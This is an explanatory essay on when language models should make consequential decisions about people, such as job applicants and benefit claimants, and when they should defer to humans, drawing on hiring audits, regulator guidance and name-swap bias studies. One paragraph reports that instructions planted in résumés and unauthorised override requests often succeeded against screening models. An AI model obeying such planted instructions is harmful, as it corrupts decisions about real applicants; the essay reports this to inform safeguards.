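# When Language Models Should Decide About People and When They Should Defer to a Human

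## Decisions about individuals and the ways a model can respond

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that can process a document, write an answer or carry out a task. Organisations use these models to screen job applicants, check claims for public benefits, moderate online posts and sort information for the police. Many of these uses involve consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's job, money, housing, liberty, access to services or ability to speak. The operator is the organisation that runs the model and is accountable for its use. For each case, someone has to decide whether the model's answer should take effect by itself or a person should make the decision.

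### One application, three outcomes

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited models that screen résumés. The audit used an opening for a backend software engineer, who builds the parts of a website or app that run on a server. The job required backend experience and three skills: building REST APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data), querying databases in the language SQL, and automated testing. The researchers started with a résumé that met every requirement, then made versions with some of the evidence missing, including one that left out SQL.

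Suppose a real applicant sends in that version. A screening agent, meaning a language model connected to the employer's recruitment software, finds no mention of SQL in the file. The applicant may never have used SQL, or she may have used it every day for three years and forgotten to write it down.

If the model decides, its output takes effect without a person reviewing the case first. The software rejects a job applicant and emails her without anyone at the company reading her résumé. If the model escalates the case (or defers, which means the same thing here), a human decides. The applicant waits longer, but a recruiter can phone her and ask about her SQL experience. The recruiter can also reject her without phoning, so escalation makes a better decision possible but doesn't guarantee one.

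The model can also decline to give any judgement about her. If the employer's software has a queue for such files, a recruiter picks hers up and starts from scratch. If it doesn't, her application sits there until the employer fills the job, which to her looks a lot like a rejection. Declining makes most sense when the question itself is a bad one, such as when a manager asks which applicants are likely to have children soon, because sending that question to a recruiter doesn't improve it.

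An adverse decision is one that goes against the person, such as a rejection, the denial of a benefit, the removal of a post, or a flag for suspected fraud. Operators can treat adverse decisions differently from favourable ones. An employer might let the model shortlist anyone whose résumé documents all the requirements and send everyone else to a recruiter. This is an example of selective deferral, in which the model decides some cases and escalates the rest by a stated rule. Under this employer's rule, the model never rejects anyone, and a recruiter reviews the applicant with no SQL on her résumé.

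### Approving, ranking and flagging

The employer also has to choose what kind of judgement to request, which affects the form errors take and how people can find them.

An approval concerns one person and one standard. Whether the engineer meets the requirements doesn't depend on who else applied, so a reviewer can check the answer using only her file and the job description. But a yes-or-no answer can hide large differences in a model's assessment. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from the backend résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. Yet when they asked only for a verdict, the model shortlisted every version every time.

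Scores hold more information, but an employer needs a pass mark to turn them into decisions, and the right pass mark differs between models. Across the four models tested, the score that best matched each model's own shortlist verdicts ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that kept a pass mark of 60 while switching models could end up approving different people without changing the job requirements.

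In a ranking, the engineer's place depends on the other applicants, so a reviewer who has only her file can't tell whether she belongs in fifth place or fiftieth. No one is rejected until the employer sets a cutoff, for instance by interviewing only the top twenty. Escalating a case to a recruiter is also awkward, because moving one person above the cutoff pushes another below it.

Rankings can also depend on the order in which a model sees the résumés, which has nothing to do with qualifications. Roy and colleagues tested this with résumés whose relative strength they had set in advance. When they showed the models pairs of résumés in both orders, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. When they showed the models four résumés in all 24 possible orders,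 the strongest did best when it came last. An employer doesn't know in advance which real applicant is stronger, and so would notice the effect only by repeating the comparison in a different order.

A flag starts an investigation. For example, a model that checks benefit claims might mark one as possible fraud, after which an official asks the claimant for bank statements and perhaps holds the payment until they arrive. Escalation also sends a case to a human, but with the question still open and without the suspicion a flag creates. Because of that suspicion, a flag counts as an adverse decision even though a human makes the final finding. Flags also draw attention away from everyone else. If officials investigate only the flagged claims, they will learn about the model's false alarms but almost nothing about the fraud it missed.

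### When a recommendation amounts to a decision

Many operators would object that their model only recommends. How much this objection matters depends partly on how many employers have such tools. SHRM, the US-based association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. That figure covers all AI, including software that only schedules interviews, so the share using language models to judge applicants must be lower. It probably also overstates use among employers in general, since firms with HR staff tend to be bigger. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, put the share of firms using AI in any business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

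The volume of applications is a large part of the reason employers use these tools. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes per application, one recruiter would need more than 20 working weeks to read them all. At least 9,900 of the applicants will be rejected whatever the method, so it is tempting to spend the available hours on the likely hires.

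The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, contacted 37 employers during 2025, and most thought that their tools only supported human decisions. According to the ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making), 16 of the 37 were probably making automated decisions. The ICO had picked employers that looked likely to use such tools, so the proportion can't be applied to British employers as a whole. The evidence came from voluntary conversations and documents rather than an audit, and it covered automated recruitment tools generally, not just language models.

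A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that sorts job candidates into red, amber and green. The hiring manager can open everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The green candidates therefore get a human decision. The ICO treats the red rejections in the same hiring round as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

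The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score and answers, with the CVs available, before making the final choice. The software could be identical in both cases, but the second recruiter looks at the lowest-ranked candidates too. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said that they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's advice to applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), warns that those who score below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter can look at their application.

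Opening every file helps less if the model also shaped what is in it. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters about generative AI. The recruiters generally believed that they kept the final say, but AI was also helping to define job qualifications, draft interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said, so the researchers call it an "invisible architect". If a summary leaves out the engineer's database work, a recruiter who reads only the summary will reject her in good faith. With 22 volunteers from more than 560 people approached, the study can't show how common this is, but it does show how someone can have full authority over a decision and still have little independent material on which to base it.

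### Who chooses to defer

The choice to hand a case to a person can sit with the model, with the operator or with the law.

Without instructions on when to defer, a model makes that choice case by case, usually without anyone noticing. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out that an agent that sends a reply or commits a change has also chosen not to ask for guidance. They describe the agent as comparing its estimated chance of being right with a threshold, and escalating the case if the estimate is lower. Thresholds varied widely across the eight models they tested, and neither a model's size nor its design predicted them. An employer that gives no instructions therefore gets whatever threshold the model came with, and a routine upgrade could double or halve the number of applicants who reach a recruiter.

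The operator can take the choice away from the model with a written policy, such as a rule that no applicant is rejected until a recruiter has read the file. The policy must also specify who may make exceptions. In the hiring system that Roy and colleagues designed, a recruiter may request an assessment, but only a designated administrator may waive a requirement. The model can judge that three years of PostgreSQL (a database system that uses SQL) satisfies the SQL requirement, because that is interpreting the evidence, but it should not drop the requirement, because that would change the rule.

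A rule against unreviewed rejections is safer in the recruitment software than in the model's prompt, because the software can block the rejection email until a recruiter has opened the file. In tests by Roy and colleagues with weak controls, requests from insiders who had no right to override the rules succeeded about 65% of the time, and instructions that candidates had planted in their résumés succeeded about 96% of the time. Spelling out permissions and marking off the résumé text from the instructions cut those rates to 1% and below 6%, but with 10,000 applicants a few per cent is still a lot of people.

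Legislators can set rules for when a model may decide about a person and when it must defer to a human. UK data protection law has special provisions for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no meaningful human involvement. The ICO considers recruitment decisions likely to qualify. Until February 2026, the law prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. It now generally permits them if the employer applies certain safeguards, which resemble the older ones and include a right to human intervention. An applicant can use this right to bring in a human after the decision has been made, but only if she knows that the decision was automated.

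A model's confidence can conflict with an employer's policy. If a model is 99% sure about a case that the policy reserves for a recruiter, it should still follow the policy, because the employer may have reasons for it unrelated to accuracy. Escalating a case the model was free to decide is less serious, because it only takes up some of a recruiter's time.

### Measuring the results

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the engineering job, and the model decides 800 cases and escalates 200. The deferral rate, the share of cases escalated, is 20%, and the coverage, the share the model decides, is 80%. Both numbers describe workload and don't measure whether the decisions were good.

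Suppose the model shortlists 300 of its 800 applicants and rejects the other 500. If 30 of the shortlisted applicants lack a required skill, they are false approvals. If 40 of the rejected applicants have every required skill, they are false rejections. In a benefits office, a false rejection denies money to an eligible family, and a false approval pays someone who doesn't qualify. When a model flags claims, the closest equivalent to a false rejection is an investigation of an honest claimant.

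Those 40 people are 8% of all the model's rejections and 13% of the 310 qualified applicants whose cases the model decided. A qualified applicant would presumably care more about the second figure. A published error rate is incomplete unless the operator also states which group it is a percentage of.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model reports 90% confidence on 100 applications and gets 90 of them right, it is well calibrated at that level. If it gets 75 right, it is overconfident, and any policy that escalates only the low-confidence cases will let too many errors through. A model's confidence can also be accurate on average but far off on particular sets of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used GPT-5-mini's escalations to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true figure of 78%, but it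 was 38 points too low on one set of loan applications and 27 points too high on one set of Wikipedia comments. An employer would have to check calibration on its own applicants, and probably separately for each kind of job.

All of these measures require someone to know the right answer. Roy and colleagues knew it because they had built the résumés themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju counted a model as right when it matched what people had done, so a loan decision was right if it agreed with the lender's past decision, whether or not that decision was fair. Employers have less information than either group of researchers. They discover some false approvals when a new hire can't write a database query, but they never learn that they wrongly rejected an engineer who then went to work somewhere else.

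## Reasons to decline, to escalate and to decide

An employer has to choose how to respond to each application even if it can't see all its own mistakes. People who have thought hard about how to choose disagree, partly about facts such as error rates and partly about what an employer or a public office owes the person whose case it handles.

### The case for declining

A common argument for having models decline is that only someone who can be held accountable should judge a person, and a model cannot be. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for a bad reason may have to explain herself to a manager or a court, and may lose her job. Nobody can fire or sue a model, and retraining corrects it but does not punish it.

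A company can answer for its software even when a model makes the decision, but the vendor and the company using the software may each point to the other. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana, who studies hiring algorithms at Chapman University, as saying that the hiring firm, not the vendor, is legally exposed. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its product had passed him over for more than 100 positions. Only after he sued did a judge rule that Workday can count as an employer under US anti-discrimination law, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. The accountability argument is therefore a good reason to settle who answers for a model's decisions before it makes any, but it doesn't show that the model must refuse to decide.

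Some choices between people rest on contested values, which is another argument for declining to make them. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. They object to the common claim that machines must be an improvement because people judge so badly.

A technical question can also involve a value judgement. Suppose a tool flags defendants who are likely to reoffend if a court releases them on bail. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 would reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 would. The tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct, and the tool catches 80% of the people who would reoffend. But it also flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).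 Designers of bail tools can't equalise all the common measures of false alarms at once (Huq, 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*), and more data won't settle which measure matters most.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that handing the question back to people doesn't solve the problem of uneven errors, because human decisions can spread errors just as unevenly and make more of them in total. Giving up a model can also make results worse. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

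A model's refusal to assess an applicant can also act as a rejection if no recruiter picks up the file, which is a real risk at a large employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied positions that drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for recruiters to read them all. The researchers believe that employers very probably rejected the people whom the software didn't recommend. Those people had received low scores, not refusals, but a recruiter who works only from a list of recommended names won't see either kind of file.

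### The case for deciding

One reason to let a model decide is that the people it would replace can be biased and make mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated people with non-native accents. Name-swap audits have also directly measured racial bias in human hiring. Huq concludes that on tasks either could do, machine learning often produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than people do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which researchers estimated that relying on a model instead of judges could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%.

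Huq limits the claim to high-volume decisions made by programs that have learned from many past cases with known results. A language model that reads résumés may not have learned from comparable records. An operator that wants to rely on this argument has to compare its own model with its own staff.

People are also slow. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A backlog of 600 cases would then take 50 hours of work instead of 1,800. The shorter wait would matter to a claimant who is owed the money and has rent due. Delay also hurts job seekers, since long unemployment can use up their savings and damage their health.

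Speed justifies automatic approvals much better than automatic denials. Waiting harms a claimant who is entitled to approval, but if she is wrongly denied, a faster decision only lets her appeal sooner. An office could get much of the benefit of speed by letting the model approve claims or defer them to a human, but never deny them. It would have to accept some false approvals, though, and might never recover the money.

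### When many employers use one model

Human inconsistency can help an applicant, because the next employer may judge her differently. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They argue that this rule, taken alone, generally wrongs nobody, because an employer has no general duty to choose efficiently. But if many employers buy software with the same quirk, an applicant it rejects has nowhere else to find work. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole area of life requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

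In Creel and Hellman's example, 1,000 people apply for jobs and ten of them are qualified. One model picks all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another picks all except Alice. Both models are right about 99.9% of applicants, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If ten employers all use the first model, all ten reject Juan and none rejects Alice. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random, each still wrongly rejects one qualified person, but Juan and Alice each have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. Creel and Hellman recommend randomising like this when several models perform about equally well.

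Buying from different vendors may not be enough because, as Creel and Hellman point out, models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues say the same of models that share a base model, which would include hiring products that run on the same language model.

Employers can lose as well, even if the shared model is better than their own recruiters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person, choosing in random order. Suppose one applicant is outstanding, but a firm that fails to spot her ranks her too low to hire her. If each firm's recruiters spot her half the time, independently of the other firm's, one of the firms will hire her 75% of the time. If both firms use a model that spots her 70% of the time, she is hired only 70% of the time, because when the model misses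 her, both firms do.

| A firm's own chance of hiring her | Firm uses its recruiters | Firm uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival uses its recruiters | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Rival uses the model | 32.5% | 35% |

A firm improves its chances by adopting the model, whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, the chance that either firm hires her is 70%, down from 75% when both relied on recruiters, because both firms now miss her whenever the model does.

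Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that the danger to applicants is smaller than it looks. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the employers share a model, although sharing one changes which ten. An applicant who comes second at the first firm may be top of the list at the next, because the person above her has already taken a job. Hedden and Raghavan worry more about losing information, because if nobody ever hires the people a model ranks low, nobody finds out that the ranking was wrong. In their simulations, a single shared ranking that averaged many firms' separate estimates did better than either an ordinary shared model or fully separate ones, though they doubt it would be practical to build.

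Other theoretical work is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms consider what their rivals will do, instead of all interviewing the same top scorers.

The argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of jobs, though. A bank that wrongly turns down one borrower doesn't have to lend to another, and a benefits office that wrongly denies a claim doesn't pay the money to someone else. Even when the number of unemployed people stays constant, that does little for Juan if he is always one of them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that he would be, since any decent model should respond to new experience and qualifications.

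### Rejection everywhere in real hiring data

Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in real job application records from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover 3,372,132 people, who sent 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions.

The software, which was not a language model, had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Models for particular roles, trained on the play of at least 50 current employees and a set of random profiles, then scored each applicant's play. On average they recommended 58% of applicants. pymetrics kept the game results for 330 days, so a person who applied for several jobs in that time relied on the same results for each one.

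The researchers use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where the software turned a person down for every position they applied for. This happened to 10% of those who applied for four positions, or roughly 3,600 people. The study's headline figure is 4% of those who applied for ten positions, which is about 20 people out of only 522.

If each decision were an independent draw at the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% of people would get four rejections through bad luck. The researchers made this comparison more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than expected by chance, regardless of how many positions people had applied for. They ran the same test on an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies probably had few screening vendors in common,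 and the results matched what chance would produce.

A difference between the two groups of applicants weakens this comparison. Kline's team made its invented applicants about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every company to turn down. Real applicants differ in ability, and some would collect more rejections than chance predicts even if every employer used its own recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so their data show that rejections clustered on the same people, but not how much of the clustering came from the shared vendor.

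Because the software gives the same answer every time, the researchers could also calculate what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs linked to ones they had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

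A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that recruiters consider, and the researchers couldn't see what employers did next. They cite other work on smaller applicant pools, where people in the bottom half of a ranking were still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the time.

The study also found larger racial gaps in some positions than across all applications. Under US guidelines, a selection process may need investigating if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. No racial group fell below that threshold when all the applications were pooled. When each position was analyzed separately, 10.6% of positions fell below it for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications and 14.7% of Asian applicants'. Such a gap doesn't prove illegal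 discrimination. Also, only about 40% of applicants had stated their race.

### The case for escalating

A person can tell a human reviewer things that aren't in the file. Huq repeats a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when somebody looked into it.

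A rule that escalates only uncertain cases might well have missed hers, because a false record can look exactly like a true one, and a model can then be confident and wrong. Catching such errors requires asking the person, or at least giving her a chance to object.

Being heard may also matter for its own sake. Huq discusses research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others suggesting that people are more likely to obey the law after an official has listened to them, although other researchers have challenged the evidence.

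Even so, Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He argues that human reasoning can be as opaque as a machine's, and that a hurried hearing before a powerful stranger may be more humiliating than an impersonal calculation. He adds that a human check can do more harm than good to the people it is meant to protect. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed to achieve any of its aims in European data protection law, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to give people some agency through means other than human reviewers.

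*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. An operator could then let the model decide first and bring in a human reviewer when someone objects. This would take far less staff time than reviewing every case, but, like the UK right to human intervention, the right would help only people who know about it and have time to use it.

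Escalation achieves little if the reviewer approves recommendations without checking them. Under the Nevada plan, a human referee reviews every recommendation, so formally a person makes each decision. But five minutes is little time to check a ruling against a hearing transcript and the evidence. Disagreeing also takes more work than signing, because the referee must revise the draft and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Referees could end up approving most drafts without anyone telling them to. The state could restore the three hours referees had for each case, but claimants would then wait as long as before.

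### What measurement can settle

Many of these disputes are about facts. An operator can give the same files to its model and its recruiters and compare how many mistakes each makes. It can record how often reviewers change a result for the better, how many days escalation adds, and what happens to the files the model declines to decide. Researchers could find out how much systemic rejection comes from shared software if they had data from several vendors and a separate measure of how good the applicants were.

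Other disputes would remain even with perfect data. Creel and Hellman think it is worse for one person to get ten undeserved rejections than for ten people to get one each. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates don't have equal claims, and that fairness may simply require giving jobs to those with the strongest claims. They also see little benefit in having a human read an application if the applicant still doesn't get the job and never learns that a human read it. Someone who believes that people are owed a hearing will disagree, whatever the error rates are.

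Some measurements depend on a value judgement. The same recommendations from the pymetrics software passed the four-fifths test when the researchers pooled all the applications, but failed it for Black applicants at 82 positions when they tested each position separately. An operator has to decide which applicants to compare before it can report whether its model treats groups equally.

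## Name-swap audits of hiring decisions

If a screening model rejects more Black applicants than White ones, the totals don't show why. The two groups may have different experience or have applied for different jobs, or the model may be reacting to race itself. A name-swap audit tests whether the model is reacting to race. The auditor submits applications that differ only in a name that signals race or gender, and counts how often each version succeeds. Economists call this a correspondence experiment, and used it on human employers long before anyone tried it on a language model.

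### Building and running an audit

An audit could start with the résumé of the backend engineer who left out SQL. The auditor replaces her name with Emily Walsh on one copy and Lakisha Washington on another, and changes nothing else. The auditor submits each copy to the model in a fresh session, so that it can't compare them, and records whether the model advances the applicant to the next stage, usually a phone call or an interview. Researchers call that a callback. After repeating this with thousands of résumés, the auditor calculates the callback rate for each group of names. The difference between the two rates, in percentage points, is the callback gap.

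Choosing the names takes some care. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known audit of human employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were far more common among Black babies than White ones, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't recognise them as distinctively Black, although the birth records showed that they were.

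An audit also needs many names, because a model may react to a particular name for no obvious reason. *Fragile preferences* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of direct comparisons, even though the researchers had chosen names that avoided cues about race and ethnicity. With only one name per group, an auditor could easily mistake such a preference for racial bias.

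A human recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so auditors of human employers send résumés that differ in small ways. They assign the names at random so that neither group of names gets better résumés on average. If a model keeps no memory between sessions, auditors can give it the same résumé under both names, so each pair is a fair comparison by itself.

### What human employers did

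In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience would.

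The researchers usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. The racial gap in callbacks was therefore wider among the stronger résumés.

The researchers saw no difference in how most employers treated the two groups, mainly because 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Among the employers that did treat them differently, 111 favoured the White names and 46 favoured the Black names. A fair number of individual decisions therefore ran against the average bias, even though that bias was large.

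Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, described an experiment in which fictitious applicants sought entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Bommasani and colleagues later reanalysed this experiment. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate.

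Firms varied widely around that average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Firms that made their calls from a central office had much smaller racial gaps. The software that ran the firms' job sites made little difference, so Kline and colleagues thought it unlikely that screening algorithms explained why some firms were worse than others.

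### The same test on fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design as closely as they could, with language models in place of recruiters. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the mix of firms in the 2022 experiment, and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names, with one given a Black name and the other a White name. Each of the fourteen models judged all 24,024 pairs.

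Gao and colleagues told each model that it was an HR manager and asked it to "decide whether to advance this candidate to a callback (phone screen)", answering only yes or no. The prompt included the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, followed by the candidate's profile. It didn't list the job requirements, so the models had far less information than those that Roy and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the newer models can do before answering, and set every model to give its most probable answer instead of choosing among likely ones at random.

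The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved 91% of candidates. The breakdown below of its decisions on the 24,024 pairs uses two exact counts from the paper and two estimates based on the callback rate.

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| **White name: yes** | about 21,200 | 953 |
| **White name: no** | 443 | about 1,400 |

The callback rate for White names is everything in the top row divided by 24,024. The rate for Black names is everything in the left column divided by 24,024. Both include the 21,200 or so pairs in which the two candidates succeeded, so when one rate is subtracted from the other, those pairs cancel out:

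gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer therefore can't show which name the model preferred. They still affect the size of the gap, because it is calculated over all 24,024 pairs. If there had been 100,000 pairs and the model had given different answers in only the same 1,396, the gap would have been half a point.

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a split of 953 to 443. If the names made no systematic difference, each of the 1,396 differing pairs would be like a fair coin toss, and about 698 would favour each candidate. The standard deviation, a measure of typical chance variation, is half the square root of 1,396, or about 19. The actual count of 953 is 255 above the expected 698, or more than 13 standard deviations.

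McNemar's test turns the same comparison into a single number. If *b* is the number of pairs that favoured the White name and *c* the number that favoured the Black name, the formula is:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6

Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for the counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a result near 186 practically never.

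The test treats each pair as independent, but four pairs share each advertisement, and a model may react similarly to all four. Gao and colleagues therefore also drew 2,000 random samples of whole advertisements and recalculated the gap for each sample. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, well above zero.

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the human gap, which they give as 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' own headline figure for the human gap is 2.1 points, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's. The situations also differ, because the human employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nearly everyone. The model's bias is easier to see in its rejection rates, which were roughly 8% for applicants with White names and 10% for those with Black names.

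### Results by model

In the table below, a positive race gap means the model favoured White names, and a positive gender gap means it favoured men's names. The flip rate, calculated here from the published counts for the race test, is the share of pairs in which changing only the name changed the decision. The gender test used 48,048 pairs and left out Grok-4.1-fast. Brackets mark gaps that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of models tested.

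| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Flip rate, race | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | (−0.35) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | (−0.16) | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | (−0.37) | 8.1% | (−0.03) |
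| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | (−0.16) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | (−0.40) | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | (−0.14) | 7.4% | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% | (−0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

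(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, apparently a slip for 2025.)

The correction matters because fourteen tests at the usual one-in-twenty standard have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. Under a stricter standard, seven of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names and the other six showed no clear racial gap. In the gender test, ten of the twelve newer models favoured women under the usual standard, and nine did under the stricter one.

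Most of these gaps are small. If 5,000 White and 5,000 Black applicants with equal résumés applied to an employer using GLM-5.1, about 80 more Black applicants than White applicants would advance. The largest gap in the study is Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point preference for women. That model advanced only about a quarter of candidates overall, so it advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The men's rate is just under four-fifths of the women's, so the model would narrowly fail the four-fifths test. No other gap in the table comes close to failing it.

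A model can also have a small racial gap and a high flip rate. GPT-oss-120b favoured the White name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421, a nearly even split (McNemar result 0.5). But in more than one in nine pairs, the decision changed even though only the name differed. The model was fair to the two groups on average, but an individual applicant could still lose a phone call because of her name. Some of the changes may reflect reactions to particular names or randomness in the model's answers, and the race test alone can't separate these. For an employer deciding which cases a model may decide, the flip rate is at least as useful as the gap, because it shows how often an applicant's result depended on something irrelevant.

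GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it is a reason to treat that model's figures with some caution.

### How solid is the reversal?

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. They suspect that post-training caused this. In post-training, developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. On their account, the earliest models reproduced the bias in that text, later training overcorrected, and better methods are now bringing models closer to neutral.

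The trend within OpenAI's models, from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, fits this account. Other companies' models fit it less well. Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1, both released in 2026, have two of the larger gaps in favour of Black names. The researchers also suggest that a common cause pushed models towards both Black and female candidates, because the race and gender gaps are correlated. But the correlation, about 0.3 across all thirteen models with both results, falls to nearly zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

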